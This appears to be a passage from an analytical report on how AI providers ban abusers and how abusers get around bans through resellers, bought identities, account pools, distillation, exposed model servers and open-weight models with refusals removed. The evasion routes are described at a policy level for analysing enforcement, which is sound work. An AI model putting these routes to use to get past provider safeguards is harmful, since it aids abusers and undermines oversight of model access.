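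Resellers may also profit from their customers' conversations. According to Qian, several Chinese developers say that cheap access mainly attracts customers and that the real profit comes from selling conversation logs, although she could not verify how common this is. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained a model on conversations bought from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reselling business through a shell company. A developer that buys conversations needs no account with the provider, so a ban can affect it only by cutting off the people whose conversations it buys.

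### What the buyer receives

Buyers often can't tell which model answers them. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services, with eight models each, using a method that identifies a model from its responses. Eleven of the 24 combinations appeared to be a different model from the one advertised. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged only 3% of honest services. On a medical exam, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right, while the versions the three services sold under that name got about 37%. Yet all three versions passed the identity test, so a service can apparently supply the right model and still weaken it, perhaps by limiting how long it reasons.

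Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 services offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 by comparing their answers to factual and reasoning questions with those of the official models. Seven of the ten cheaper services gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged official prices or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The sample included only services with English websites that accepted cards or PayPal, so it provides little evidence about the Chinese market, and some of the services may have had permission to resell.

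The test could also miss partial substitution. When the researchers simulated a service that sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to a smaller model from the same family, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

For an abuser who needs a top model, a dishonest reseller may reduce the uplift more than a ban would. Resellers can also read every request, which should worry anyone planning a serious crime. These drawbacks probably deter some abusers, but those who can afford to try several resellers may well find an honest one.

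### Bans on whole organisations

Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts so that it can act against all of them together. This stops the organisation from slowly replacing accounts one at a time, but the Alibaba case shows that it works only if the provider finds every pool of accounts. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so closing a shared network can interrupt several campaigns, though it may not end any of them.

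Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused access to any business more than half owned by companies based in China or another unsupported region, wherever the business operates. Qian explains that this closed a loophole for foreign subsidiaries. The rule is simple to apply once the provider knows who owns a customer, but fraudulent accounts don't reveal this, and the rule also excludes honest subsidiaries.

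*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that individual users in China frequently complain on social media about losing access to Claude without warning. These bans follow Anthropic's rules on location, but most of the people affected have presumably done nothing harmful with the model. Some then turn to resellers, where their ordinary traffic makes abusers harder to detect.

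A provider can also make access less useful to the organisation it wants to stop. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning before showing it, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training. The company says Zhipu gave up trying to copy its Fable model's hacking skills because the safeguards spoiled the results. Such measures work on every account in a pool, including those the provider hasn't found, but honest customers also lose access to the full reasoning.

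### Identity checks

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Its systems can trigger this check when they detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. It hasn't said how many users it checks, how many fail or how many of those return.

Qian doubts that the checks will work. Sellers already offer false identities and recruit real people to pass checks for them, and she expects a reseller to replace banned accounts within hours. She gives no source for that estimate, so it is only a rough guide to how quickly resellers regain access. She also says she could still use Claude in mainland China without triggering a check.

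Even a check that sellers can beat adds to the cost of each account. Qian cites an earlier black market where verified iris scans for the identity project Worldcoin sold for under $30. At $30 per identity, Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would have cost about $160,000, or 54 cents for each of the 300,000 requests. Alibaba's 3,500 accounts would have cost $105,000, or about a third of a cent per exchange if they had kept up the peak rate for ten days.

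Identity checks are therefore most expensive for pools that spread their requests thinly across many accounts, which pushes operators towards fewer, busier accounts that are easier to notice. But much of this benefit disappears if the provider checks only suspicious accounts, because an account that sends six requests a day may never look suspicious. Checking everyone would close that gap, but it would mean asking millions of honest people for their documents and turning away those who have none or don't want to share them.

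People who sell their identities may suffer as well. Qian warns that criminals could reuse their faces and documents for financial fraud, leaving the sellers with the legal consequences.

### Limits on free credit

Resellers can collect free credit with little more than the effort of registering. Emily Sands, head of data and AI at the payment company Stripe, told Fortune (2026) that fraudsters often open many accounts at one AI company and at several others. Okta logged over 105,000 automated attempts to register, from 251 IP addresses, at a company offering free trials of an AI video service. Kirk says this took a month, but Okta's technical write-up gives dates three years apart, probably because of a typing error.

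Small obstacles could make reselling free credit unprofitable. As of July 2026, AWS gave new customers $100 in credit that they could spend on AI models. The seller whose rates Okta published charged 5–15% of the official price, so it could turn that credit into only $5 to $15. If each new account cost more than that to obtain, the seller would lose money. A $30 identity check would be enough to cause this, and so would a much smaller starting credit.

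Anthropic offers startups between $25,000 and $100,000 in credit, and Google offers up to $350,000. At the same resale rates, $100,000 in credit would bring in $5,000 to $15,000, which could pay for a convincing fake company. Okta found a second seller that attributed its discounts to startup credit.

Anthropic responded in February by tightening verification for startups, educational accounts and security research programmes, which it said fraudsters exploited most. Honest users of these programmes are often the least able to pay full price, so delays and refusals are likely to hurt them more than they would a large company.

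Okta recommends requiring a passkey, a login credential tied to a person's device, for every new account. It has not yet seen passkeys in the registration fraud it tracks. This is encouraging but weak evidence that passkeys would prevent this fraud, because fraudsters have little reason to deal with them while other services don't require them, and because Okta sells the technology.

### Lawsuits and pressure on other companies

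In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using customers' stolen keys to access models on its Azure OpenAI service and selling that access to people who made abusive images. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that the seizure had led some members of the group to turn on each other. The reported conflict suggests that the seizure hurt the group, but doesn't show how much it reduced resold access.

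Lawsuits barely burden honest users, because they add no checks and close no legitimate accounts. But they are slow, and courts can't easily reach defendants abroad. Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the means to go after resellers. Finding them should not be the main difficulty, since many advertise openly.

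Resellers also depend on other companies to keep their websites and relays running. When Okta reported one seller to Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, Cloudflare put a warning in front of the seller's main site but declined to act against a related address. Pressure on hosting companies would have to be broad, because the first 10,867 relays Team Cymru found were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them.

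Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper. The researchers don't attribute the closures to enforcement, and many of the small, anonymous businesses in this market would probably fail without it.

### What a change in price would show

Bans have not made resold access expensive for ordinary customers, who currently often pay less than people who follow the rules. But a higher resale price would not by itself show that enforcement had improved. If the price of resold Claude access doubled from 10% to 20% of the official price, bans could have made accounts harder to replace, or a new model could have attracted more buyers. The amount of resold traffic would help distinguish these explanations, because effective enforcement should raise the price and reduce traffic, whereas stronger demand should increase both.

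Cutting free credit would also raise the resale price and reduce the traffic, even if the provider did it only to save money. Doubling the resale price might deter very few buyers, since they would still pay a fifth of the official price.

A fall in price is just as ambiguous. Thieves might have stolen a large batch of keys, or resellers might have found an easier way to open accounts. But frequent bans could also lower the price, because customers would pay less for an unreliable service. Better Chinese models would also lower it by giving customers an alternative.

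The advertised price can also be far from what customers pay. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. When Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to resellers and official services, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official count. If a reseller charges a tenth of the official rate, the input for a 1,000-token request should cost a tenth of the official charge. With 4,200 extra tokens it would cost about half the official charge, and with 60,000 extra it would cost about six times as much as the official charge. The researchers confirmed at only one reseller that customers paid for the extra tokens, and the effect is smaller for long requests. Still, a reseller under pressure from bans could raise its real price without changing the advertised one, or keep its price and supply a cheaper model.

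A comparison between providers would be more convincing. If Anthropic began checking the identity of every new customer, and resellers then raised their prices for genuine Claude access but not for access to OpenAI's models, the checks would be the likely cause. The published prices can't support such a comparison because they come from different sellers at different times. Even a clear rise would mainly show the effect on the typical customer, a developer looking for a bargain, while a criminal who expects to earn thousands of dollars from an attack could pay the higher price.

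## Moving to another provider or a locally run model

An abuser who finds resold access too expensive or unreliable can open an account with another provider, or download an open-weight model and run it. This is called displacement. The new provider can also ban the abuser, but nobody can revoke access to a model once it has been downloaded.

### Why nobody can revoke a downloaded model

A downloaded model runs on its user's own machine without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot cut off access. If the developer takes the files down, existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, permanently ends the developer's ability to control who uses the model or to withdraw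 it.

The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people can disable such safeguards by retraining the model on harmful examples. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it retrained them to be harmful and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. This result is more reassuring than a model's refusals, because retraining can't easily give a model knowledge it never had. The safety report nevertheless calls it a key gap in the evidence how well protections for open-weight models work in the real world.

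A company that hosts open-weight models can ban a customer, as any other provider can. Such a ban is weak because the customer can get the same model from another host or run it themselves.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the closed model (one whose developer keeps the files) that an open-weight model equals, then counting the months between the two releases. AISI did this for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model from just under seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

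The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a newer estimate for hacking, based on GLM-5.3. The Decoder reports another estimate, from a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks.

| Measured by | Kind of task | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
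|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | The best since January | 4 months on average |
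| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The estimates agree fairly well for hacking, but Epoch AI's and CAISI's figures for overall ability from the same month differ by a factor of two, probably because they chose different tests and models. It is also unclear whether open-weight models are further behind at hacking than at other tasks, since CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite of Epoch AI's.

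An open-weight model can look more capable on some tests than on others. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. If other open-weight models also do better on public tests than on new problems, an abuser with an unusual task would lose more from a ban than the table suggests.

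These estimates don't cover dangerous biology, where the evidence is mainly about refusals. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that the most cautious model refused almost all its dangerous questions, while even the best open-weight model refused less than half. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so its result doesn't show how much uplift the model provides.

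### How long a ban delays an abuser

Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by *G* months, and a provider bans an abuser *a* months after closed models first became capable of what the abuser needs. If the ban holds and the abuser has no other route, then

longest delay = G − a, or zero if a is larger than G

If open-weight models lag six months behind, an abuser banned two months after a capability appears has to wait up to four months for an open-weight substitute. An abuser banned after eight months can switch immediately. For example, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly equalled the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Someone who needed that level of help and lost access in April would have waited about two months for GLM-5.2. A ban in July would have caused almost no delay.

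By contrast, an abuser who always needs the best model available stays about *G* months behind for as long as the ban and the gap last, because better closed models are available by the time an open-weight model catches up with February's. This might apply to an attacker competing against defenders who keep improving their systems, but not to a spammer who needs fluent text, which open-weight models have been able to write for years.

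A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the newest closed model is. yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of ability, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at that time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

The difference was larger in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked them to build exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The best closed models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in about 20 cases on average, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 never did. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in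 one of ten attempts. Moonshot later released the model's weights, according to TechInformed.

These comparisons overstate what an abuser loses by switching, because the institutes measured the closed models' full ability with their outer safeguards turned off. Those safeguards would have blocked some of the same requests from an ordinary customer. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no active defenders and a route through it had been deliberately planted.

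The formula assumes a steady lag between closed and open-weight models, which may well not hold. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. If they take a year, bans from the strongest models will be more useful than the current lag implies. On the other hand, developers who train on a closed model's outputs may shorten the lag.

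### When the abuser has several routes

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to combine the open-weight route with others, such as theft or resold access. The model covers a developer's decision to withhold a model's weights, but the same arithmetic works for a ban. Each route has a rate at which it succeeds, and the rates add up:

average wait = 1 / (rate of route 1 + rate of route 2 + …)

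Suppose waiting for a good enough open-weight model takes six months on average and finding a reliable reseller takes one month. The combined rate is 1/6 + 1, or about 1.17 a month, so the average wait is about 26 days. Without any open-weight models it would be 30 days. The quickest route therefore determines most of the delay, and the open-weight lag matters mainly for abusers whom the provider can keep out by other means. (The calculation treats the routes as independent and equally likely to succeed at any moment, which is a crude description of model releases.)

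Commey's main concern is that withholding a model may delay defenders more than attackers, because a state agency or criminal group has more ways to get a substitute than a small company protecting its own network does. This is much less of a problem with bans, because other customers keep their access unless the provider bans one of them by mistake.

### What a substitute costs

Price is not much of an obstacle to switching, and an abuser would save money on a task that an open-weight model can do reliably. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on its simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

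These are the developers' advertised prices for hosted access, though, so the developer can still ban a customer who pays them. Customers could avoid this by running the model on their own hardware, but the strongest open-weight models are too large for a home computer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with data-centre chips, and, according to the news site Forkast, Kimi K3's files take up 1.4 terabytes. An abuser could rent such servers. The rental company could also cut them off, but it normally wouldn't see the requests they send to the model.

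Smaller open-weight models cost less to run but lag further behind the best models. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year of their release. If that still holds, someone banned two months after a model's release could wait up to ten months for an equivalent that runs on one good graphics card, or about four months if they can rent servers. Bans therefore probably affect amateurs more than well-funded groups, even when both turn to open-weight models.

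Some serious attacks are already affordable. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. A criminal group could easily pay that, and a ban from every closed model would not have prevented these exploits.

### What abusers do

Many abusers don't wait for a ban before using a second model. OpenAI said in February 2026 that abusers may use different models at different stages of their work, as a Chinese influence operator had done. Anthropic found that the hacktivist who attacked European political parties had AI agents check findings from several models. A criminal group broke into an AI company and took its keys to several providers' models. If one provider bans such abusers, they may only shift their work to a model they already use.

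Some users deliberately keep accounts with several providers. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group, whose government targets are mainly in South and Southeast Asia, that used tools to pool accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. To cut off a group like this, all three providers would have to find its accounts at about the same time.

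Clear cases of someone moving because of a ban are rarer. The people OpenAI banned and later linked to an operation on Claude may be an example, but they might have been using both models all along. To show that a ban caused a move, someone would need to see the abuser's activity with both providers before and after the ban.

State and criminal hackers evidently still want closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group continues to see both using commercial models, and Lawfare mentions one hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. One of the groups in Anthropic's report tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. According to the security company Transmit Security, Google concluded in February 2026 that criminals often struggle to develop capable models of their own and depend on hosted ones.

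This is good evidence that abusers prefer closed models, but weak evidence that they need them. Resold access is cheap and stolen access is free, so most abusers have had little reason to switch. Google and Anthropic also see their own users best, so if their bans drove every careful criminal to local models, the companies would see few of those criminals.

### Criminal use of local models

Security companies that monitor criminal forums report more use of locally run models. Flashpoint says that AI tools trained for crime that people can run on their own machines became widely available in the first half of 2026. ThreatDown found over 6,000 models labeled as having their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Users downloaded these models more than 22 million times in 30 days.

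Both companies sell protection against such threats, and neither figure is a count of crimes. One person may download a model many times, and people also want unrestricted models for fiction, security research or to avoid irritating refusals. The downloads do show that a banned abuser could easily find a model that doesn't refuse, but they don't show whether that model would be capable enough for what the abuser wants to do.

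Investigators often can't tell from a crime which model the criminal used. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and is highly confident that criminals developed the exploit with an AI model. It doesn't believe the model was Gemini, but doesn't name another. If the criminals used a locally run model, no provider has a record of the work.

### Other people's model servers

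An abuser without suitable hardware might also use someone else's. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models, and by default it doesn't require users to log in. If an owner leaves an Ollama server open to the internet, strangers can use it at the owner's expense. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites one count of nearly 20,000 exposed servers and another of 152,137 over 362 days. The second is larger partly because it includes servers exposed at different times.

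To learn how strangers use such servers, Elzer and colleagues set up four honeypots, decoys that record visitors' activity. The decoys imitated Ollama but had no model behind them. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, they received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for information about the software or the available models.

Another 56,063 requests asked for a model's output, usually something trivial such as a sum or a repeated word. These were probably automated checks of whether the server worked. Only 19 prompts were openly harmful, about one in 3,000. Visitors also asked the servers 501 times to download models with their refusals removed.

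This suggests much more interest in finding open servers than in using them for crime, but the decoys could not show how people use a working server. Two gave fixed replies, and the other two could answer only common prompts, simple sums and requests to repeat something. A visitor who wanted help with a real project would have quickly noticed these limits and left. The count of harmful prompts would also miss requests that look innocent, such as translating text for a scam.

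A stranger who misuses an exposed server can lose access if its owner closes it, which isn't a risk for someone running a private server. But the owner can't recognise the misuse without checking the server's activity, and someone who never set a password is unlikely to do that.

### How much harm the substitute leaves

The case against bans rests on an argument that researchers first made about releasing models. According to Commey's summary, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argued in 2024 that the risk of an open model is only its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the risk from its substitutes. They found too little research at the time to estimate marginal risk for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In a separate essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in the email filters that catch phishing.

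By the same reasoning, a ban prevents only the harm that an abuser can't do with the next best model. The principle is hard to dispute, and some results also support the sceptics' conclusion. In the test of covert biology questions described earlier, GPT-5 added nothing for a user who already had a strong open-weight model. Lawfare argues that open-weight models already speed up the work of expert hackers, although they can't yet run whole campaigns on their own. The gap between models matters less to experts because they can supply the judgment the model lacks.

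The main reply is that closed models remain better at the hardest work. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the gap is less in hacking knowledge than in sustaining a long operation, recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into success. These are the abilities that an attacker with little skill most needs from a model. But Irregular also found that the gap is narrowing on some long tasks. No publicly evaluated model could solve one set of tasks at the end of 2025. Closed models had their first successes on that set in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since succeeded on it too.

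Providers can monitor how people use closed models, so an abuser who stays with a provider may reveal victims, accomplices and plans that a local user would not. This is an advantage of hosting, but it can also count against a ban, because the provider can no longer watch an abuser who moves to a local model. Closed models are also easier to use, since the customer doesn't have to rent servers or set up software. That probably matters most to casual abusers, who may give up when they lose an account.

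The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for experts and for tasks that open-weight models already do well, such as writing propaganda. It is weakest for unskilled people who want a model to carry out a difficult attack, at least until open-weight models catch up.

Some people think developers should deal with the problem before release. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

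Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that defenders benefit too, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Papadatos thinks this benefit is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals. The models already published will stay available, whoever is right about future releases.

### Sharing information between providers

Providers can make it harder for banned users to move between closed models by warning one another. Anthropic says it shares information about its cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and OpenAI publishes its threat reports partly so that other companies can recognise the same abusers. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about threats.

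A warning from one provider to another can contain a technical clue, such as the address of a server that an abuser controls, or it can identify a person. Technical clues are easier to share but go out of date when the abuser changes servers. Names, payment details and conversations are more useful for finding someone under a new account, but privacy law restricts sharing them. In the European Union, for instance, a provider needs a legal basis for passing on personal data. Rival companies that agree to refuse the same customers could also face accusations of collusion under competition law. It is safer for each provider to investigate a warning and then make its own decision. That takes longer but reduces the chance that one provider's mistake will lock an innocent person out of every service.

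Sharing information between providers has helped in individual cases, such as the Kenyan influence operation that Anthropic found after a tip from OpenAI. But the companies have not published how long the abusers kept access to the second provider, or how long they would have kept it without the tip, so there is no good evidence yet on how much sharing shortens that access.

Providers may find it easiest to start with stolen keys. When thieves take one company's keys to several providers' models, the first provider to notice can alert the company, which can then revoke all the keys. No provider has to disclose a customer's data to a competitor.

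## Enforcement totals and wrongful bans

A provider's enforcement totals include every account it bans, while threat reports describe selected cases. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier figures below come from Anthropic's February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 updates to the same page.

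| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

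### What could explain the eightfold rise

The number of bans depends on at least four things:

bans = N × (v × d + (1 − v) × f)

Here *N* is the number of accounts, *v* is the share that break a rule, *d* is the share of those that the provider bans, and *f* is the share of the other accounts that it bans by mistake. If mistakes are rare, there will be eight times as many bans if *N*, *v* and *d* each double, or if *N* alone grows eightfold. Anthropic's page gives the total number of bans but none of these four quantities.

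Growth in the number of users probably explains part of the rise. Fake sign-ups may explain more of it, because a reseller who keeps replacing banned accounts adds to the count with each new ban. A high total can therefore be a sign that bans aren't keeping people out. But the account pools that Anthropic has described are far too small to explain the increase. Alibaba's roughly 25,000 accounts would make up only 0.2% of the 11.4 million.

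Wider rules also raise the total. In August 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy as grounds for a ban. By January 2026, it had added violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The January wording already applied to the 1.45 million bans in late 2025, so it can't by itself explain the later jump, although stricter enforcement of the same rules could. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic introduced a rule against repeatedly abusing Claude itself. Future totals may therefore rise even if dangerous misuse does not.

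Anthropic's child-safety figures are easier to interpret because they show how many reports came from each kind of detection. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of child sexual exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued. Anthropic publishes no breakdown of bans by detection method or reason.

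The total counts a student who uses Claude for homework in an unsupported country the same as a spy who uses it to hack a government ministry. It also fell by 37% between late 2024 and early 2025, but this is weak evidence that misuse fell by a similar amount.

Appeals rose almost as fast as bans, from 52,000 to 398,000. They should have risen much less if nearly all the additional bans had hit automated sign-ups that nobody cared about. Many of the additional bans therefore probably affected people who wanted their accounts back, unless resellers also appeal in large numbers.

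### Why reversals don't give the rate of wrongful bans

Reversals rose about 25-fold between the last two periods, three times as fast as bans. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising them or more willing to give people a second chance. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

The people who appeal aren't a random sample of banned users. Someone who did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than a spammer with 50 other accounts, which would make the 10.6% reversal rate higher than the share of all bans that are wrongful. But some honest users never appeal, perhaps because they don't see the email or find it easier to switch to another service. Reviewers can also reject a valid appeal.

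The possible range of wrongful bans is therefore wide. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and every reversal corrected a mistake, there were 42,000 wrongful bans, or 0.4% of the total. If the share of appeals that succeeded is also the share of all bans that were wrongful, there were about 1.2 million. The 3.5% appeal rate doesn't narrow this range, because it doesn't measure how many users had a good reason to appeal.

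Timing also complicates these figures, because an appeal filed in January may concern a ban from December, and Anthropic may not decide it until July. If many of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June, the reversal rate among decided appeals was higher than 10.6%.

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and social media companies, overturned more than three quarters of the decisions it ruled on in its first months, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. But it also ruled for the user when a company failed to send it the disputed content, so the overturn rate partly measures how often companies took part.

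### What other providers publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives numbers for government requests and child-safety reports, but no worldwide total of banned accounts. The main public figures on enforcement against users, for OpenAI and several other companies, come from reports required by the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). These reports cover how online services moderate content, including when they suspend or close accounts.

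The reports leave out much of the relevant misuse. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, a developer forum and the Sora 1 video generator. OpenAI doesn't list its API, so the figures probably exclude abuse of stolen API keys, and they cover only users in the EU. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is narrower still and covers only some features of the Claude.ai website between May and December 2025.

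Microsoft (2025) says its search and AI features don't generally involve content moderation in the DSA's sense. It reasons that the DSA is mainly about content that users provide to a service, such as a post or a video, whereas someone who asks a model for an image is usually creating it for their own use. Microsoft still reports that in the first half of 2025 it temporarily or permanently restricted access to its Image Creator 8,253 times because users had tried to get past the safety systems.

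Microsoft received 3,711 appeals about Image Creator in the same period, equal to 45% of the restrictions. This percentage may not be comparable to Anthropic's 3.5%, because the same person could appeal several times, and Microsoft says that the appeals are worldwide but doesn't say whether the restrictions are. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026 gives 1,817 appeals about image and video creation, but no number of restrictions.

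Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not the Gemini app. Google's *PDF Download Center* also has a separate DSA report for its other platforms and hosting services.

In its reported figures, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so a user who was warned but never lost access appears as suspended. If one piece of content leads to several actions, OpenAI counts each one separately. It also reports the median time it takes to act on outside reports, but for a broad category it uses the median of the subcategory medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory contains. If OpenAI handled 1,000 reports of one kind in an hour each and two reports of another kind in 99 hours each, the category would show 50 hours. OpenAI measures these times from when someone sends a report, so they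 exclude any abuse before then.

The European Commission has classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, published on 31 August 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations that come with this status, which include assessing and reducing risks to public security.

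Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that these obligations also include independent audits and data access for approved researchers. They clearly apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. How far they apply to ordinary chats is unsettled, although Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to consider the chat function as a related system.

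### Why a good detector can still flag mostly honest users

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are used for dangerous misuse. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 900 abusive accounts and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are abusive.

This happens because honest accounts outnumber abusive ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces many wrongful flags. To make half its flags correct while still catching 90% of abusers, the provider would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 honest accounts. If it instead required stronger evidence, and so caught 60% of abusers and wrongly flagged 0.01% of honest accounts, about 38% of flags would be correct, but it would miss 400 abusers instead of 100.

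When abuse is common, a much smaller share of the same detector's flags are wrong. Suppose the provider also receives a wave of 1 million sign-ups, half of them fake. With the same error rates, the detector correctly flags 450,000 fake accounts and wrongly flags 500 honest ones. If the provider banned every flagged account in both groups, 2.3% of all bans would be wrongful, compared with 92% of bans for dangerous misuse. The overall share of wrongful bans can therefore be low even when the share is very high in the category that matters most for safety.

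Human review can remove most of these mistakes. If reviewers confirm 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly confirm 2% of the honest ones, the 10,900 flags lead to about 855 correct bans and 200 wrongful ones. The share of bans that are correct rises from 8% to 81%.

But reviewing 10,900 flags at five minutes each takes about 900 hours, so if they all arrive together, ten reviewers working eight hours a day need more than 11 days. Abusers near the end of the queue keep access in the meantime. Sorting the queue by severity helps, but a careful abuser may look less dangerous than a legitimate security student.

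OpenAI said in its DSA report for 2024 that an automated system tracks each account's violations and sends warnings, while trained staff typically review the individual violations that could lead to closure. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans averaged about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take more than 650 full-time reviewers working every day, so Anthropic probably closed most of these accounts automatically or in groups.

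Whether a provider should act before review depends on the harm it expects. In the example, cutting off every flagged account immediately stops one abuser for every 11 honest users who lose access. This is worthwhile if

harm one abuser could do during the review > 11 × harm of cutting off one honest user during the review

An intruder who can break into a company in three hours may well meet this condition, but a spammer probably doesn't. If half the abusers have a spare account ready, acting early stops half as many, and the 11 rises to 22.

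### When the wrong people lose access

On 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that employees lost the conversation histories, integrations and saved skills they used in their daily work. The suspension email cited a usage policy violation without specifying it, and the only way to appeal was a web form. According to NDTV, Belo executive Patricio Molina said the company had no idea which rule it had supposedly broken.

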